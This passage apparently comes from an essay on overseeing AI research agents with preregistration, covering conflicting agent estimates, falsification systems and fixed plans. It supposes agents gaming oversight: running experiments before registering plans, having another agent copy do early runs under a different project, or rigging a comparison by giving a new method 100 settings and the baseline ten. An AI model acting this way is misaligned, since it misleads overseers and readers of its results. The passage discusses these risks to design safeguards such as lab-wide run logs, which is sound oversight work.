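The two results conflict less than they seem to. For each extra 10 units of vitamin D, the first agent estimated a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire. The second agent's estimate was close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had too little evidence to tell whether there was a link. A plot of both estimates with their intervals would make this clear, but the two written conclusions would not.

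Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system of agents that designs a series of tests to falsify a hypothesis and limits the overall false positive rate. But it works only with existing databases, and they argue that many claims need new experiments.

Balani and Panda found that instructing a model to attack a result can also lead it to cast doubt on a real effect. The overseer should therefore ask for tests that the claim could pass or fail, and set the passing score beforehand.

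### Objections to fixed rules

Preregistration can leave room for exploration, although critics worry that it discourages discovery because nobody can plan for a surprise. The best-so-far line is a fair record of a search if its caption labels it as one, and the agent can test any surprising result separately. Vaccaro's template also allows plans in stages, with rules such as making a task harder if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

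An agent could also run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and declare that data collection has not begun, but accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie. With agents, a laboratory doesn't have to rely on a declaration if its own software launches and logs every run, because it can reject any plan dated after the first run. The log has to cover the whole laboratory, or another copy of the agent could do the early runs under a different project. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also recommends recording the set of candidates behind each claim, which would show how many results the agent had to choose from.

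An agent can also follow every rule of a bad plan and still produce a misleading figure, for example if the plan gives the new method 100 settings and the baseline only ten. *Comparing dream to reality* points out that sticking to a faulty plan is poor statistical judgement. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* lists legitimate reasons for a change, including unforeseen events and false assumptions. In such cases, the agent should show both the planned and revised figures and explain the difference.

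The best time to catch a bad plan is before the runs start, which is when reviewers of registered reports check plans. At that point, giving the baseline another 90 settings only requires editing the plan, and neither the agent nor the overseer knows which method the change will favour.
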